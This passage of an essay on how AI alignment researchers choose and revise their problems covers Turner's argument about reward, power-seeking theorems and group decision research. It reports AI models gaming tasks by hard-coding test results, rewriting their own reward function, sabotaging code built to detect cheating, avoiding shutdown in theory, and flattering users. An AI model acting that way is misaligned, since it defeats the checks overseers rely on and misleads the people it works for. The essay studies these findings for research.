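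Turner wanted researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize and instead study how training builds good ways of thinking into a system. He kept the same goal but changed the problem because he thought the old problem rested on a false assumption. He supported this with an argument about how training works and offered no new experiment.

Some critics thought Turner had overstated his point and that fewer people had made the mistake than he believed. The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed more sharply, arguing that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. A clear example is a program that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note that his essay was about methods that adjust the network directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

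### The power-seeking theorems

The same change of mind affected Turner's earlier work. In 2021 he and several colleagues proved theorems about optimal policies, meaning ways of acting that collect as much reward as possible. Suppose a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and then choose among $n$ others. If nothing is known about the rewards in advance, each of the $n+1$ outcomes is equally likely to carry the highest one, so the optimal policy keeps running with probability

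$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The figure is 75 percent with three outcomes to choose from and 99 percent with 99. People cited the theorems as evidence that advanced AI would tend to avoid shutdown and seek power.

Turner came to regret this use of the work. The proofs are correct, but they show what holds for most reward functions, assuming a system that maximizes its reward perfectly. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rarely produces perfect maximizers. If trained systems don't pursue their reward at all, we can learn little about most of them from a theorem about most reward functions. The relevance of these proofs, like that of Minsky and Papert's, depends on whether their assumptions fit the machines people build.

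Other results narrow the gap. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a version that does not require optimal behavior, only that changing some setting can redirect the system from any outcome to any other. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of DeepMind showed that a trained system would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming that it learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received and that some further simplifying assumptions hold. Whether training gives systems such goals is still an empirical question, so Turner's criticism weakened one argument for expecting AI to seek power but did not show that AI won't seek power.

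### What reward hacking adds

Turner had argued that a system starts with no knowledge of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. This was a mistake for language models, which are pretrained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model's thoughts include "this will score well" and it then does score well, training can strengthen that thought. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this in 2022, although his original essay warned that he had not analyzed pretrained language models.

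By then models were often cheating on tasks, and many people took this "reward hacking" as proof that reward was their goal after all. In a later essay, Turner objected that the term covers two things. Specification gaming is taking a shortcut, such as writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Reward optimization is pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly all known cases are specification gaming. Turner also cites an Anthropic study in which researchers gradually led a model toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

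He almost conceded the point anyway, drafting a post that admitted some of his predictions were wrong before he remembered that they had not been about specification gaming. Authors can misread even their own written framing if a central word has two meanings.

The evidence for Turner's view is weaker than the figure of 8 in 33,000 suggests. A system that pursued reward might write in the test results because that was the easiest way to get it, and it would then look the same as a system that had only learned a bad habit. Turner admits that nobody knows how to distinguish the two reliably. A model that writes about getting a high reward may just be using the phrase to mean doing well.

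Turner has published conditions under which he would count his main prediction as false. Someone would have to train a system with ordinary reinforcement learning and show that it prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. It would have to choose this way more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. Publishing these conditions is much better than leaving critics to guess, but the last one is too narrow. A system that sought reward only by gaming its tasks would not meet it, so Turner would not have to count his prediction as false even if reward were the system's goal.

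In 2025, researchers at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. In one test, it tried about 12 percent of the time to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers repeated the training with a prompt that called cheating acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The rewards favored the same cheats in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain if reward alone determines what a system pursues.

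In the other experiment, Turner and colleagues asked a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it did, and trained it on the remaining honest answers with the request removed. The model then cheated more often than before training. The honest answers probably still contained some of the thinking that the request had prompted, and training strengthened it. Google's accident with the penalty on written reasoning is consistent with this explanation.

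These results support Turner's claim that researchers should look at what training strengthens, not only at what it rewards. They do not rule out that models will come to seek reward. Turner now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may pick up the idea from human writing that smart AIs always want reward.

### Comparing what people gave up

| Change | Problem | Method | Main reason |
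|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's new research of 2017 | Kept | Added software and experiments | Faster progress |
| MIRI's turn to policy, by 2024 | Replaced | Replaced | Too little time, and more hope for politics |
| Bensinger's concession on language | Kept | Unaffected | AI learned language earlier than expected |
| Turner's 2022 argument about reward | Replaced | Replaced | The old problem assumed that systems seek reward |
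| Turner's 2025 correction | Kept | Unaffected | Language models know about reward before the training starts |

Everyone in the table kept the goal of making advanced AI safe. MIRI's turn to policy and Turner's 2022 argument are reframings in the strict sense because they also replaced the problem, though only Turner called the old problem a mistake. The concession and the correction changed forecasts, and the 2017 research changed a method.

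Insiders started most of these changes. MIRI's leaders reported their own failure, and Turner was criticizing a view he had held for years. Barnett was an outsider, and his is the only case where the two sides disagreed about whether anything had changed. That may be because outsiders have to argue from what a group published, while insiders can act on doubts they never published.

A group can tell whether it chose the wrong problem or just ran out of time by asking whether it would return to the problem given twenty more years. If trained systems do not pursue reward, extra time would not make it worth looking for a reward that is safe to maximize. If agent foundations was only too slow, a long halt to AI development would be a good reason to resume it. Bensinger's reply suggests that MIRI's leaders would need more than time, but they have not said whether they would want a better theory,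 better researchers or a different problem.

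## Why research groups do not notice

Insiders started most of the changes of direction at MIRI and in Turner's work, but it took them years. Turner and MIRI's leaders were capable and wanted to be right. Such people are slow to change direction partly for psychological reasons and partly because of who gets paid to stay in a field.

### Who stays and who leaves

The alignment researcher John Wentworth opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Streetlighting means working on a problem because it is tractable, not because solving it would advance the goal. Wentworth believes that most alignment researchers do this, and he attributes it mainly to selection.

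His example has two new researchers with ordinary computer science degrees. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue and a person judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob has some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work helps humanity survive.

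To see how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on a tractable one. Each year, half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people are left on the hard problem and 73 on the tractable one, so roughly 85 percent of the field works on the tractable problem.

The calculation doesn't use the importance of either problem, so it would give the same result if Bob's problem were the right one. Wentworth himself allows for this. The 85 percent is therefore not enough for a newcomer to conclude that experts have judged the tractable problem important, or for a critic to conclude that they are streetlighting.

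Convenience can select ideas in the same way. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers. One thinks alignment is so hard that nobody should be racing to build AGI. The other's views could, if read loosely, permit the race, so the company adopts them.

Wentworth uses "flinching away" to explain why newcomers drift toward easier problems during their first project, which selection alone doesn't explain. Carol studies the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In the extreme case, nobody could detect a failure or learn from it. She briefly wonders whether there is a way to manage without accurate sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by saying that the easier version is a useful step, or that it will help with near-term AIs, which can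 then solve the harder one. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers how to justify it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

He gives no data for this, and his account is hard to refute because he says anyone argued out of one such reason will promptly find another. A researcher with good reasons would say the same things as Carol. Newton also started with an easier version of his problem, but he knew roughly which complications he would have to add. Carol's colleagues could ask her which ones she will have to add.

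Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because in his experience they can see ways to start on the hard problems when others can't. He wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blames the present situation on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

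### What the critics replied

Wentworth assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and tries to explain why. He says answering every researcher's defense would fill hundreds of pages, and he refers readers to earlier essays by himself and Soares.

Several replies to the essay concern its premise. One critic pointed out that nobody has proved that the approaches Alice and Bob tried must fail, and that people often give up at the first apparent hurdle. Alice "correctly" realizes that she has no traction only because Wentworth wrote the story that way. A real Alice would face the difficulty Duhem described and could not be sure whether her problem was hopeless or just hard.

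Another critic guessed that clinging to hard problems had done as much harm as streetlighting. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so many of them must be wrong, and a theorist who ignores tractability can spend years on an irrelevant problem. A third commenter gave the opposite history, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds", and said the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on real models.

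In the most productive exchange, a commenter compared alignment research to language research, where skeptics had for years dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that brought nobody closer to real understanding. The commenter argued that progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on that problem. Wentworth answered that in alignment the bad work attracts the most attention, and that much of it clearly won't be relevant once other parts of the problem are solved. But he thought interpretability was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times more time than he expected them to have. His complaint about interpretability, one of the field's largest areas, is therefore that the work is too slow, not that it addresses the wrong problem.

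The critics also corrected a claim about recruitment. Only about 20 percent of participants in the last four rounds of MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had been undergraduates, and about half had been working professionals. This weakens Wentworth's case against the student clubs but not the selection argument, because Alice would still leave and Bob would still stay if they were older.

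One junior researcher's account supports that argument. He wrote that he would have stopped grinding out papers sooner if short-term grants had not required visible progress. The mix of published papers also fits the argument. Of 2,328 AI safety papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 were about interpretability and 27 about agent foundations. But theorists often publish elsewhere, and these counts can't establish which subject deserves more people.

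### Methods that used to work

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out an amount of water using three jars. A practice group first solved several problems that could all be solved by filling jar B, then pouring off enough to fill A once and C twice. The group then got problems with a shorter solution, and one problem that the practiced method could not solve. The last row of the table comes from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that used the same task.

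| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Practiced method, B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | Works | None |
| Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | Works | A − C |
| Extinction | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | Gives 9 | A − C |

Most people in the practice group kept using the long method on the critical problems, while almost everyone without practice used the short one. Pressure made this worse. When Luchins gave the task to 98 schoolchildren as a timed test that would count toward their grades, only three solved the extinction problem, compared with 42 percent without the pressure.

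Luchins believed that additional practice made no difference to people's flexibility. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased. A long run of success may therefore make a research group worse at seeing alternatives.

People usually don't notice when a solution they already have is directing their attention. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed expert chess players a position with a familiar winning combination and a shorter, less familiar one. Players who had found the familiar combination said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports that recent eye-tracking work on arithmetic puzzles found much the same in people who never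 switched approaches. A written list of the other framings a group has considered is therefore better evidence than its sincere report that it considered them.

Failure may not break the habit either. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* suggests that people can get stuck repeating a strategy that has never worked. Part of the evidence is that people who failed a similar puzzle repeated their unsuccessful moves more often than those who solved it, but people who fail also have more time to repeat themselves.

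All these experiments are about methods. Luchins always gave his participants the right problem. The participants are more like an office group that keeps adding training examples than one that has misidentified the cause of forbidden actions. People probably hold on to framings at least as firmly as to methods, since framings have no equivalent of the extinction problem, where the old method gives a visibly wrong number.

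### Commitment after bad results

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw studied what people do when their own choice turns out badly. He had 240 business students play the financial vice president of a company with two divisions. Half of them first chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that a predecessor had made this choice. Staw then told some students that the chosen division had done well over the next five years and others that it had done badly, and asked them all to split another $20 million between the two divisions.

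Students who had picked a division themselves and seen it fail gave it an average of about $13 million. The averages in the other three groups were between about $8 million and $9.5 million. Putting more money into a struggling division can be sensible, but students who inherited the same bad results gave much less. Staw assigned the students to groups at random, so the difference came from having made the first choice.

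The effect does not always replicate. In 1993 Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, including three direct repetitions of Staw's design, and found little sign of it. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that responsibility for the original decision increased commitment on average, and that many other factors also affected it. A group should treat this as a risk that varies with the situation.

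Staw's students had only their opinion of themselves at stake. A researcher who has spent five years studying vague instructions may also have a reputation, students and a grant that depend on that work. But the researcher knows far more about the work than Staw's students knew about their imaginary company, and what looks like stubbornness from outside may be based on that knowledge.

### What a group talks about

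Even when one member of a group has seen the decisive evidence, the others may never hear about it. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good qualities. When every student read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose A. For other groups, the experimenters divided the information so that each student saw only a few of A's good qualities and preferred B. The four students still had all the information between them and could talk freely, but only 24 percent of these groups chose A, while 71 percent chose B.

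Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, and $n$ people know it, the chance that it comes up is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact that only one of them knows. The students also had little reason to look for more facts, because most of them already agreed on B.

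This result has held up better than Staw's. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups, and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. But experimenters design these tasks so that the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, so the figure doesn't measure how often real meetings go wrong. In the office group, the person who knows that agents hold unneeded passwords might be an administrator who attends one meeting in four and assumes that everyone else knows too.

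People's jobs may also influence which problem they see. In Dearborn and Simon's study of executives, five of the six in sales named sales as the company's main problem, but only five of the seventeen others did. If jobs made no difference, there would be about a 3 percent chance of at least five of the six sales executives naming sales. Dearborn and Simon had asked all 23 to consider the company as a whole, so loyalty to a department does not fully explain the pattern.

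Later researchers found the effect weaker and more complicated. James Walsh used a similar exercise with 121 managers in 1988 and found little evidence that their backgrounds narrowed what they saw. In 1997 Janice Beyer and colleagues concluded that experience in one area may make managers overlook other areas more than it makes them notice their own. Overlooking is the more serious danger for a research group, because language specialists who notice vague instructions do no harm unless they also miss the passwords.

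### Funding, recruitment and friendship

If everyone in a field shares a framing, doubts about it have to come from outsiders. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its members meet through web forums and career advice, and their forecasts, research papers and prize competitions rest on shared ideas about existential risk. A student who arrives through a reading group may therefore learn the field's framing of the problem before learning how to question it.

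Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in detail rather than examine parallel ones, such as researchers who study present-day harms of AI. So we can't tell from their study whether AI safety is more closed than other young fields. A shared framing also isn't necessarily wrong, since chemists share one too.

Funding and social ties are also concentrated. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. The article discloses that the foundation is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners at the organizations they work with or assess. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers outside universities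 why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Inside companies, staff may avoid certain problems before anyone forbids them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and communications staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there also said that optimistic claims about AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. The article names neither source, and they may be the same person. The avoidance they describe would not show up in the published record, because the papers were never written.

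Other evidence suggests that the field is not uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective of the field, people who had worked in it for years disagreed about whether its leaders had made strategic mistakes. One critic said that the leaders had meant to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities and achieved the opposite. Another commenter made a version of Wentworth's selection argument that covers the whole of AI, replying that capabilities may have been much easier to advance, in which case the same outcome could have happened without a mistake.

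The field has opened up since Ahmed and colleagues described it. Safety papers grew from 0.3 percent of those accepted at the three main conferences in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known connection to a safety organization or funder. Only about 16 percent did in 2026, though the count probably misses some connections. Most of the growth now comes from people outside the original community. They may not bring new framings, because a newcomer who wants a publishable project has the same reasons as Bob to choose a tractable one.

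### AI systems as researchers

Research groups are giving more of their work to AI systems. If the office group asks an AI to raise the share of correctly interpreted instructions, the AI may run 500 experiments and raise it to 99 percent without investigating what caused the forbidden actions, because that wasn't part of the assignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his analysis of how automating alignment research could fail, distinguishes kinds of research by how people can judge the results. Some tasks have a numerical measure of progress, such as a score for honesty. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. In conceptual research, which includes identifying threats and choosing an overall strategy, people can only think and argue, and they don't find out afterwards whether they were right.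 Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be the hardest to automate safely, because developers need reliable judgments both to train AI systems and to know when to trust them, and people have a poor record of settling conceptual questions.

Choosing a framing is often conceptual in this sense, so automation is likely to go fastest on work whose success can't reveal that the problem is wrong. Carlsmith also warns of sycophancy, in which an AI tells people what they want to hear. He imagines developers who ask AI systems for an overall plan and get one that plays to the flaws in their thinking. A group that asks its AI "How can we make agents interpret instructions better?" has already shown it which answer they would welcome.

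Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks people can probably build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without major new conceptual advances, and that automated experiments could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. Automated experiments would also make it easier to test rival framings. The office group could compare clear instructions, different rewards and fewer passwords in a week, but only if somebody asked for the comparison.

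An AI could be excellent at choosing the next experiment on a given problem and still be poor at noticing that the problem is the wrong one. An evaluation that gives an AI a research problem and scores its solution measures only the first ability, so a high score is no evidence that the AI would question the framing it was given.

A group could test the second ability directly by giving an AI researcher the forty office incidents, including the twenty-five in which the owner had plainly stated the prohibition, and asking it to improve the interpretation score. The group would record how often the AI pointed out that misreading could not explain most of the incidents. The group should then repeat the test with the request "Reduce forbidden actions", which states the goal without assuming a cause. If the AI finds the mismatch only after this second request, it has the ability but accepts the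 framing it is given, and the group can fix this by changing what it asks. The group also needs a version in which vague instructions did cause most of the incidents, to check that the AI doesn't simply object to every problem.

Running a thousand copies of the same AI would not replace this test. Copies with the same training and instructions know much the same things, so they are likely to miss the same rival explanations, and their agreement might add little to the opinion of one copy.

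## Reviewing an agenda and deciding whether to change its problem

People rarely raise doubts about an agenda's framing unprompted, so a research group has to set aside time for them. It can hold a review with five steps: listing the agenda's assumptions, arguing for a rival problem, imagining that the agenda succeeds but its goal is not met, saying what each result would change, and bringing in outsiders. Psychologists and management researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly on students and business plans, so the evidence for using them on research agendas is indirect.

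### Sort the assumptions

Richard Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff developed a method for finding the hidden assumptions in a company's strategy. According to the Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, the company forms groups of six to eight people. The members of each group should get along, but the groups should differ as much as possible in what they know and how they see the problem. Each group lists its assumptions, often by considering everyone with a stake in the plan, and drops any whose opposite would make no real difference.

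The group then rates the remaining assumptions for importance and certainty. *Assumptional Analysis* (Kilmann, 2011) uses a certainty scale from 50 percent, where an assumption is as likely to be false as true, to 100 percent. The office group's plot might look like this.

| | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | Owners know which actions they forbid. | Most forbidden actions follow a misreading. An agent that reads an instruction correctly will obey it. |
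| **Less important** | Most instructions are in English. | Owners will write longer instructions next year. |

Kilmann calls the top right cell the "critical region" and compares relying on the assumptions in it to building a house on quicksand. The group should collect evidence about those assumptions first. It may also find that an important assumption is false, as the office group would if it counted the incidents in which the owner had plainly stated the prohibition.

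Next, the groups present their plots to one another. They may ask only clarifying questions until everyone has finished, and then they debate. Any assumption they still disagree about becomes a question for research.

Kilmann once held a nine-hour workshop for twenty specialists in organizational change, divided into three groups by specialty. The groups' lists of stakeholders were about 95 percent the same. But when their representatives compared assumptions, they found that each specialty took for granted that the other two had already done their work. The human resources specialists, for example, assumed that employees already trusted each other and that the departments were well designed. Kilmann believes the exercise changed how the participants thought, but admits he has no scientific results to support this.

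Research groups can easily make the same kind of assumption. The office group's language specialists may assume that the security staff have removed unneeded passwords, while the security staff assume that agents obey the instructions they understand.

A serious weakness of the plot is that the group rates the certainty of its own assumptions. If everyone in the group shares a false assumption, they will rate it as certain and nobody will check it. People from outside the group should therefore make their own plot, and the group should start by checking the assumptions on which the two plots differ most.

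The method also comes from business, where a company can sometimes make an assumption true. Kilmann even says that any conclusion can become true if people influence the stakeholders it depends on. The office group may be able to persuade companies to adopt its training, but if misreading doesn't cause the forbidden actions, persuading people won't change that.

### Argue for a rival problem

In dialectical inquiry, which Mason proposed in 1969, half of a group recommends a plan and writes down its assumptions. The other half builds a different plan on opposite assumptions, and the two halves debate until they agree which assumptions to keep. In devil's advocacy, the second half criticizes the first plan without having to propose another.

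In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared these methods with consensus, in which people discuss a problem until they agree. Both kinds of debate led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same advantage and drawback among middle managers, with no difference between the two kinds of debate. Practice improved the managers' decisions and shortened the time they needed.

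It is unclear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) studied 25 groups and found the reverse of the 1986 result on assumptions. Devil's advocacy did better, though it took longer. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also supported devil's advocacy, which led to better decisions than an expert's advice without debate. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) counted 52 studies in fifty years. The experiments favor devil's advocacy, while studies of real organizations suggest that dialectical inquiry works. Case studies usually have no comparison group, so the experiments are better evidence.

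A group reviewing its framing still has a good reason to choose dialectical inquiry. To change its problem, the group needs an alternative, and a devil's advocate can win the argument without proposing one.

The benefits of debate may also be smaller than they sound. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either kind of debate produced better recommendations and assumptions than their members did on average. That is a low standard, because a group that could identify its best member could also beat the average by following that member.

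The person who argues for the rival should believe in it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere minority with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate and found that the sincere minority stimulated more and better solutions than any of them. An earlier study found that an assigned advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. If someone in the office group believes that the training rewards cause the forbidden actions, that person should argue for it, and if nobody does, the group should invite someone who does.

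Sincere disagreement also has drawbacks. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles and concluded that disagreement over strategy among top managers harms their relationships, the way they share information, and their companies' results. Part of the link to poor results may exist because managers of failing companies have more to disagree about. But top managers can also argue about strategy for years, while the debates in the experiments ended with the session. A research group should therefore set a date for its debate, and end it by having both sides design an experiment that would change their minds.

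### Imagine success without the goal

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise for teams about to start a project. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially ones that would normally be politically unwise to mention, and then they take turns reading them out. In one session, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the team's software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

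A research group should imagine that its method worked but the harm it was meant to prevent still happened. If its members imagine an ordinary failure, they will mostly think of reasons why the method didn't work, such as a lack of money or data. The leader of the office group should tell the members that three years have passed, that agents now interpret 99 percent of instructions correctly, and that the agents still do what their owners forbid. Every explanation the members think of is then a possible fault in the framing.

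Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Many people have repeated this figure, but the experiment behind it did not assess the quality of the reasons. Collins explains in *The premortem* that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might.

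Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Collins describes one in which 178 students evaluated a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) also reports a drop in confidence, among 53 students who considered a plan to make everyone at a university change their email password. Its second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, but an experiment that small could easily have missed one. Lower confidence is an improvement only when people are overconfident, and the exercise would probably lower a group's confidence in a sound framing too.

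The best evidence for premortems comes from an experiment with 101 experienced program managers and engineers, which Collins also describes. Teams of four to six people had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and a panel of experts then judged their ideas. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the rare but serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the scenario. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River Site and concluded that the premortems had greatly helped teams identify risks, though the reviewers were evaluating a method they already used.

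The exercise can also give people excuses. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame bad luck or other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The office group might similarly blame owners for writing terrible instructions or companies for releasing the agents too early. To prevent this, the leader can ask each member for at least one reason for the imagined failure that would mean an assumption on the group's own form was false.

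Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and reduce support for a plan, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay it. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. A research group needs a record to compare with what happens later, but the record can leave out who gave which reason.

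### Say what each result would change

*Preventing Childhood Obesity* (Robinson and Sirard, 2005) proposes a rule for deciding whether a study is worth doing. Researchers should know beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result, and at least one result should be able to change what someone does about the problem. Robinson learned the rule from Halsted Holman, a Stanford professor of medicine, who taught it to young doctors for ordering medical tests. Every medical test sometimes gives a false result, so a test that can't improve a patient's treatment can only do harm.

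Robinson and Sirard give an example of a study that would change nothing, whatever its results. It would test whether children in dangerous neighborhoods get less exercise and gain more weight. If the study found no connection, most researchers would blame poor measurements or a small sample. If it found that crime made children more active, nobody would recommend more crime. If it found the expected link, people would still not know how to make neighborhoods safer, and they already had good reasons to try. Robinson and Sirard would rather choose a way to make neighborhoods safer, such as a neighborhood watch, and test whether it leads to more exercise and less obesity.

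The office group could easily plan a study that fails this test, such as one that measures whether agents misread vague instructions more often than clear ones. The group will continue if they do, and if they don't, it will probably decide that its examples weren't vague enough and continue anyway. A trial that gives agents instructions nobody could misread is more useful, because the group can say in advance that it will reconsider its problem if agents don't take fewer forbidden actions.

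Robinson and Sirard go further and argue that researchers often don't need to know the cause of a problem. A school can stop selling soft drinks and see whether its students gain less weight, whether or not soft drinks caused the obesity. Likewise, the office group could remove the passwords and count forbidden actions. This is good advice when people can try a solution and measure the outcome. Robinson and Sirard could also rely on the accepted fact that people lose weight when they take in less energy than they use. Researchers who worry about future AI systems can't yet test solutions this way and don't yet have a comparable fact to rely on.

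The test depends on people keeping their word. A group can promise to reconsider and then explain away the result, just as Robinson and Sirard expect researchers to do with an inconvenient finding about crime. Applied strictly, the test would also rule out exploratory work, because nobody can list its possible results beforehand. A time limit is a better control for exploratory work.

### Bring in people who did not choose the problem

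Kilmann and Mitroff observe that organizations often hire a consultant after defining the problem, and sometimes after choosing the solution. The later the consultant arrives, the greater the risk of a Type III error, because people have become more committed to one definition. A reviewer who is asked whether a research group's existing papers are good has also arrived late.

Reviewers should therefore start with the goal and the raw evidence. The office group can give its incident logs to a security engineer, a model trainer and a few agent owners, and ask each to write down what they think went wrong before reading the group's explanation. Similarly, for the hotel with the slow elevators, Kilmann and Mitroff would have gathered 15 to 20 people, including engineers, psychologists and guests, put each kind of person in a separate group, and had the groups debate their definitions of the problem.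 They add that this would be a waste of effort for a simple problem with minor consequences.

Experiments on commitment suggest that people find it easier to abandon a decision they did not make. But outsiders may still be bad at recognizing a wrong problem, because they know less about the work, may have rival agendas to promote, and may condemn an idea because it is unfamiliar. The group should be able to correct the outsiders' factual mistakes before anyone decides whether to change the problem.

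Both sides should also agree beforehand on what would count against the framing. For example, they could agree that misreading is not the main problem if agents with perfectly clear instructions still take more than 80 percent as many forbidden actions as agents with less clear ones. This also keeps the reviewers from adopting a stricter standard later.

### What a review is worth

A review takes time from research and can reach the wrong verdict. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agenda has 10 person-years of work left. If its framing is wrong, dropping it saves all 10 for something useful, and if its framing is right, dropping it loses 10. A review costs 0.5 person-years, catches a wrong framing half the time, and condemns a right one 10 percent of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the framing is wrong, the expected gain from holding the review and following its verdict,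 compared with simply continuing, is

$$10 \times 0.5\,p \;-\; 10 \times 0.1\,(1-p) \;-\; 0.5 \;=\; 6p - 1.5.$$

The review gains 0.3 person-years if there is a 30 percent chance that the framing is wrong, and breaks even at 25 percent. The result depends heavily on how often reviewers reject a sound agenda.

| Right framings condemned | Gain at a 30% chance of a wrong framing | Break-even chance | Chance that a condemned framing is really wrong |
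|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.65 | 18% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 25% | 68% |
| 20% | −0.4 | 36% | 52% |
| 30% | −1.1 | 44% | 42% |

The last column is also based on a 30 percent initial chance that the framing is wrong. In the bottom row, a framing that fails the review is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the group should ignore the result. It would then lose only the 0.5 person-years spent on the review.

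Robinson and Sirard's test applies to the review itself. With the original numbers, if the chance that the framing is wrong is below one in six before the review, a framing that the review judges wrong is probably still right, so no verdict should change the group's decision. If the chance is above about 61 percent, the group does better to drop the agenda without a review.

The value of a review also depends on how much work is left. At a 30 percent chance, the review saves more work than it takes only if more than 6.25 person-years remain. A group should therefore hold its main review early, when it can save the most work, even though it has the least evidence then.

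The group can also respond to a bad verdict by running an experiment instead of quitting. Suppose the experiment takes another 0.5 person-years, confirms nine out of ten bad verdicts that are correct, and overturns eight out of ten that are mistaken. The group runs it only if the reviewers condemn the framing, which happens 22 percent of the time, so it adds an average of 0.11 person-years of work. If there is a 30 percent chance that the framing is wrong, the expected gain rises from 0.3 to 0.6 person-years.

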